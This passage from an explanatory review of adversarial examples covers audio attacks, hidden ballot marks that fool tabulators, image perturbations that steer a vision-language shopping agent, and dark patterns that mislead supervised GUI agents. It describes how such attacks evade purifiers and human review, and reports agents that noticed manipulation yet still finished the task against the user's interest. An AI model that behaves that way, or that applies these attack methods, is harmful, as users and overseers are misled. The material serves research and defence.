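It is harder to say how much protection these scores represent, because Liu and colleagues describe the attacks only as strong, diverse and perceptual, without naming them or giving their budgets. They also do not say whether the attacks took account of the new metric, as the attack that defeated Laidlaw and colleagues' image classifiers did.

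The study also reports no listening test on attacks against the defended models. The volunteers heard only the random changes described above. The scores suggest that fewer attacks succeed, but they don't show whether the successful ones became louder, took another form or stayed hidden.

*MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also by the same group, asked 100 listeners to rate real attacks on a cover-song system and a genre classifier, but neither had a defence. The attack picks out the parts of a song that most influence the model and has a music generator recreate them, guided by the model's outputs. Listeners rated the results from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no difference).

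| Attack | Cover songs, rating | Cover songs, FAD | Genre, rating | Genre, FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA, with gradients | 4.0 | 11.25 | 3.8 | 13.85 |
| MAIA, without gradients | 3.6 | 12.56 | 3.3 | 14.68 |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 3.4 | 12.11 | 3.3 | 14.90 |
| Many-step noise | 3.1 | 12.64 | 3.2 | 15.32 |
| ZOO, without gradients | 3.0 | 13.51 | 3.0 | 15.90 |
| NES, without gradients | 2.8 | 13.93 | 2.5 | 16.26 |

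With access to gradients, MAIA was the least noticeable and most successful attack, fooling the two systems on 92.8% and 93.5% of recordings. Musical material was less noticeable than noise, as it was with the instruments Duan and colleagues added. But these systems were easy to fool, so we don't know whether a generator could still produce convincing music if a defence forced it to change more of the song.

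Within each task, FAD ranks the attacks almost as listeners do. This is compatible with its modest correlation in the larger study, because averaging over many songs hides errors on individual ones. FAD matches listeners less well when attacks are compared across the two tasks. Gradient-based MAIA on the genre task has a higher FAD than Carlini and Wagner's attack on cover songs (13.85 against 12.11), although listeners found MAIA less noticeable. A fixed FAD limit would therefore allow different amounts of audible change in different collections of music.

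### Adversarial filters

In 2026, researchers at RWTH Aachen and Leiden returned to filters like those in Sturm's experiments, but let an attack choose them. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, gave each frequency band one multiplier, which stays the same throughout the recording:

altered band = h · original band, with 1 − ε ≤ h ≤ 1 + ε

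If the bands record amplitude, an ε of 0.1 allows changes of less than 1 dB to each band, like a slight turn of a tone control. An ε of 0.5 allows changes from a 6 dB cut to a 3.5 dB boost. The filter can make a recording sound as if it came from another microphone or room, but it can't add hiss to silence or move a beat.

The attack targeted PaSST, an audio classifier based on self-attention, and CNN14, a convolutional one. The musical task was to name the instrument in recordings from NSynth, a collection of about 306,000 single notes. The other two collections contained environmental sounds and spoken commands. Accuracy fell sharply on all three, even though the attacker controlled only 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. The gradient-based search beat random filters in every case except CNN14 on NSynth, where the difference was not statistically significant.

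Adversarial training against such filters made PaSST more robust on all three collections, even when the training filters were weak. The protection declined once the attack's ε exceeded the training ε. Models trained on stronger filters lost a little accuracy on unaltered sound, and training took up to ten times as long.

This result is much better than the one Kereliuk and colleagues obtained in 2015. Part of the difference may be due to the reason they gave for the earlier failure, which was that their convolutional network took 51,300 numbers as input at a time, and an attacker could change them in far more ways than training could cover. Training has much less to cover when the attacker can only change a filter's 128 settings. The newer training also used a many-step attack. But a model that resists filters may not resist added noise, and the newer study does not report testing this.

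The measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness, because the search missed some attacks. At an ε of 1, the attacker can silence the audio by setting every multiplier to zero, but neither the gradient-based search nor the random search reliably found that solution. A better search might also find weaker filters that fool the defended model.

Dettmer and colleagues published listening examples and judged that filters with a small ε are not easily noticeable. They also think filtered recordings sound more natural than recordings with added noise. They have not tested either claim on listeners, but they recommend a study like the one by Vadillo and Santana. To show how the defence affects noticeability, such a study would have to compare the weakest filters that fool PaSST before and after adversarial training. Stronger filters would be easier to detect beside the original, but someone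 hearing an unfamiliar recording might think it was made with a cheap microphone.

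## Noticeable changes in systems that people may not check

Some defences force known attacks to make larger or louder changes to the input. This protects people only if somebody notices the change and can act on it, and in many systems nobody looks at or listens to the input when the model makes its decision.

### Refusing, tracing and reversing an attack

The argument for forcing attackers to make noticeable changes is that someone who spots an altered input can refuse to act on it, trace where it came from, or reverse what the machine did. "Dompteur: Taming Audio Adversarial Examples", which presents a speech recogniser that filters out inaudible sound, likewise argues that attacks are much less of a threat once people can hear them.

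Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker can more convincingly deny an attack that people can't easily detect, and may be able to use it for longer. But two of their cases suggest that a human check can catch an attack even when nobody sees the perturbation. If someone alters a cheque so that the bank's machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it, a teller who examines the image will see the smaller amount, and the bank will reverse the payment. Similarly, a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only guarantees that a person will review the photograph.

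In both cases, the reviewer catches the attack by reading the cheque or plate differently from the machine. A cheque fraudster may therefore prefer an ordinary forgery, and the driver may prefer fake mud, which hides the plate from people too. This complicates the argument, because if a defence leaves attackers with only category-changing alterations, the reviewer will read the same false amount as the machine and the check will stop working.

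### Attackers who don't need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that most attackers need to hide their changes. They classify attackers by what an altered input must preserve.

| Constraint on the attacker | Example | Effect of a noticeable change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from a given original | No convincing case found | The attack fails by definition |
| The particular content must survive | A pirated boxing broadcast | None, if viewers can follow the fight |
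| The input must seem real to a person | A disguise worn past security guards | The attack fails if a guard becomes suspicious |
| The input must carry some message or function | Spam email | None, if the advertisement gets through |
| No constraint | Unlocking a stolen phone with a false face | None |

When they wrote in 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had assumed rules closest to the first row.

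Noticeability clearly matters in the third row, but only while someone who might notice the attack is present. If the guards go home, the person in disguise can wear anything that fools the camera. An attack on a voice assistant has to sound innocent only if someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm commands aloud. If the device does confirm them, its reply could alert the listener anyway, so an attacker who accepts that risk has little reason to disguise the sound of the attack.

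The most noticeable attack may also be the easiest. Researchers often motivate work on small perturbations with the example of a self-driving car misreading a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People would notice a fallen sign, but the car still couldn't read it.

They also tested the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist small changes, and found that it had little protection against an attacker who didn't care how the picture looked. They altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the amount, which was meant to leave the digit readable. The classifier got none of the altered digits right. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

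The classification rests on the cases that Gilmer and colleagues could think of, so it doesn't prove that attackers never need to hide. They acknowledged that a convincing example for the first row might emerge, and a later study of voting machines comes close to providing one.

### Paper ballots with marks that voters can't see

Most American voters fill in bubbles on a paper ballot, and a scanner called a tabulator decides which bubbles contain marks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, consider an attacker who has compromised the company that prints the ballots. The attacker adds a faint pattern to one candidate's empty bubble so that the tabulator reads it as filled in. The bubble must still look empty to voters. They don't have the clean original, but they can compare the bubble with the ones beside it, so even a change visible only by comparison could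 be a problem for the attacker.

The threat is hypothetical. The researchers attacked six common types of classifier because no manufacturer had yet been certified under the federal guidelines that require manufacturers to publish how their tabulators read marks.

Mahmood and colleagues treated changes of up to 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and changes of up to 16/255 as unnoticeable in print. They set these thresholds by looking at sample images themselves. On the screen, they began to see the patterns at 16/255 and found them easy to see at 32/255. The print threshold may be higher because a laser printer imitates grey with black dots, which add their own grain, and because each altered patch is only about 5 by 6 millimetres. However, an empty ballot bubble is mostly plain paper, and people easily notice noise on plain paper, so a test with voters could put the thresholds lower.

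Printing and scanning acted like an unplanned input transformation. Before printing, a change of 16/255 made all six classifiers read all 500 empty bubbles as marked. The researchers printed the altered bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them, and used a network to remove some of the printing noise before classification. The table shows the share of these bubbles that the classifiers read correctly as empty after printing and scanning.

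| Classifier | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (support vector machine) | 84.8% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT (self-attention) | 100% | 97.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Twins (self-attention) | 100% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 99.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2% |
| SimpleCNN (convolutional) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

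No attack within the print threshold succeeded against the last two classifiers. SimpleCNN failed only when the attack could change pixels by any amount, and a voter would probably notice such changes. CaiT's result is the most worrying, because it classified every unaltered bubble correctly but misclassified 86% of those altered by 16/255. The linear classifier did even worse under attack, but it had already misclassified 15% of the unaltered bubbles, so no election office should use it.

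The attack took no account of the printer, the scanner or the noise-removing network. An adaptive attack might succeed with fainter patterns, so these figures don't establish how large a printed change has to be. An earlier step in the study shows that a poor attack can make a model look more robust than it is. With a standard loss function, an undefended ResNet-20 still classified 64% of the screen images correctly when every pixel could take any value, because rounding errors had reduced the gradients to zero. With a different loss function, its accuracy fell to zero at 4/255.

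### What voters and auditors could catch

An attack with a low success rate could still matter in a close election. Mahmood and colleagues imagine a race in which two candidates are separated by 2% of ballots and another 12% are blank, so the leader has 45% and the rival 43%. Suppose the attacker alters the rival's bubble on every ballot and the tabulator misreads one in ten.

- On blank ballots, each misreading creates a vote for the rival, who gains 1.2% and reaches 44.2%.
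- On the leader's ballots, each misreading makes the voter appear to have chosen both candidates. The tabulator returns the ballot. If 30% of these voters submit it again unchanged, it counts for nobody, and the leader falls to 43.65%.

The rival now leads by just over 0.5%, enough to avoid the hand recount that closer results often trigger. The published calculation starts from 41.5% and 39.5%, which leaves too many ballots blank, but the lead is similar. The classifier in this example has a robust accuracy of 90%, far above the best scores on CIFAR-10.

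People can notice the pattern's effects even if nobody sees the pattern itself. In this example, the tabulator returns 4.5% of all ballots with a false message that the voter chose two candidates. That would affect around 1,500 people in an average race for Nevada's state legislature, which has about 34,000 votes. Mahmood and colleagues see a greater risk to the attacker in voters whose replacement ballots also fail, because they expect repeated failures to arouse suspicion. They put the number of these voters at 43, though their stated rates imply about 100. This risk gives the attacker a reason to alter fewer ballots or accept a lower success rate.

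A voter whose ballot is returned may assume that a stray pen mark, rather than tampering, caused the problem. Mahmood and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people did not know what to do about a problem with their ballot. They also say that, in their experience, voters often resubmit the ballot.

A human audit offers better protection because it doesn't depend on seeing the pattern. People counting the ballots by hand will see an empty bubble, so they will exclude the false votes and restore the leader's rejected votes. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots and continue until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot. The audit can detect a wrong outcome but can't identify its cause. If the pattern were visible, officials could trace the errors to the printer instead of blaming a faulty scanner.

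### Web pages that only an agent reads

A web agent is a program that reads pages and acts on them for its user, for example by choosing something to buy. Lin and colleagues studied one built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent looked for a named product on a simulated shop page with five photographs. A dishonest seller could alter the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it.

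No person looks at the page before the agent chooses, because people use agents to avoid looking at every page. An owner who did look might notice a blotchy photograph.

Forcing an attacker to make larger changes can achieve very little if only the agent will see them, because the attacker can use an obvious pattern when a faint one doesn't survive compression. When Lin and colleagues tried an earlier attack limited to 8/255, JPEG compression and blurring kept the agent's choice correct on 95% to 97% of pages. Against patterns of up to 64/255 designed to survive web processing, the same defences kept it correct on only 28% to 32%. The two attacks also differed in form, so size may not explain the whole gap.

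Lin and colleagues then compared simple transformations with diffusion purifiers. The strongest purifiers processed the page in overlapping tiles at full resolution, because the agent chose wrongly much more often when the page was shrunk first. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly when the attacker knew the model but not the defence, and when they knew both. All the attacks had the same 64/255 budget.

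| Defence | Loss of accuracy on clean pages | Defence unknown | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Without a defence, the agent chose the seller's product on 43 of the 60 attacked pages. Purification therefore helped a great deal, while the simple transformations protected the agent mainly from attackers who didn't know about them. The adaptive figures are upper limits, because running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered the accuracy of the fixed-noise purifier by another 15 points and that of DC-4 by another 2.5.

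Software could check the page instead of a person. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on attacks against web agents. Some detectors caught visible image perturbations with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on imperceptible ones. A defence that forces attackers to make visible changes could therefore help even when no person is looking, if a detector checks the page first.

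A change that people can see may barely affect a program's measurements. SSNI, one of the purifiers that Lin and colleagues tested, estimates from the picture how much noise to add. When the researchers altered product photographs with smooth patterns of up to 64/255, the estimate for the altered area rose by only about 1%, because the patterns resembled ordinary image content. The agent chose correctly on 57% of attacked pages with SSNI, compared with 75% with a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount.

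### Noticing in time to act

A noticeable change can protect people directly only if someone is paying attention when it appears, has a reason to suspect an attack, and has enough time to intervene. The ballot and shopping studies did not measure whether people meet these conditions.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are page designs that push users into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Dark patterns aren't adversarial perturbations, but people can see them, and an agent's supervisor has to recognise them in time.

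In the first part of the study, Tang and colleagues tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern. They recorded whether each agent's written reasoning mentioned the manipulation and, separately, whether the agent avoided the trap. Agents often missed the manipulation, and even when their reasoning mentioned it, they tended to put finishing the task first. Earlier research cited in the study found that people can also fall for dark patterns they have recognised.

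In the second part, people watched an agent work and could stop it, take over and hand control back. The supervised agents avoided more of the dark patterns but still fell for some. Supervisors focused too narrowly, found the work mentally demanding and had limited control over the agent. Someone following an agent's cursor might likewise overlook an odd photograph elsewhere on the page. But designers make dark patterns to fool people, whereas a seller's perturbation is meant to fool the model, so supervisors might find the perturbation easier to spot. We can't tell from the study which effect would be stronger.

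Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people detect a change also depends on how long they have to decide and whether they are motivated to look for differences. A voter or shopper usually isn't looking for an attack, and may blame a strange pattern on a bad printer or a cheap camera. Listeners heard noise in Fang and colleagues' altered songs but missed the spoken commands, so they had no obvious reason to unplug a voice assistant.

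How much time people have to respond depends mostly on what the machine controls. A bank can reverse a payment days later, and election officials can recount paper ballots after the polls close. If an agent buys the wrong product, its owner may be able to return it. But if a hidden command makes a voice assistant switch off a home security system, a burglar may be inside before anyone works out what the noise was.

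Mahmood and colleagues suggest that tabulators privately alert voters when a ballot contains doubtful marks, to give them a better chance to intervene. The voter would still be at the machine and could check the bubble before casting the vote. But an alert triggered by low confidence would not appear if the pattern made the classifier confident that the bubble was filled in.
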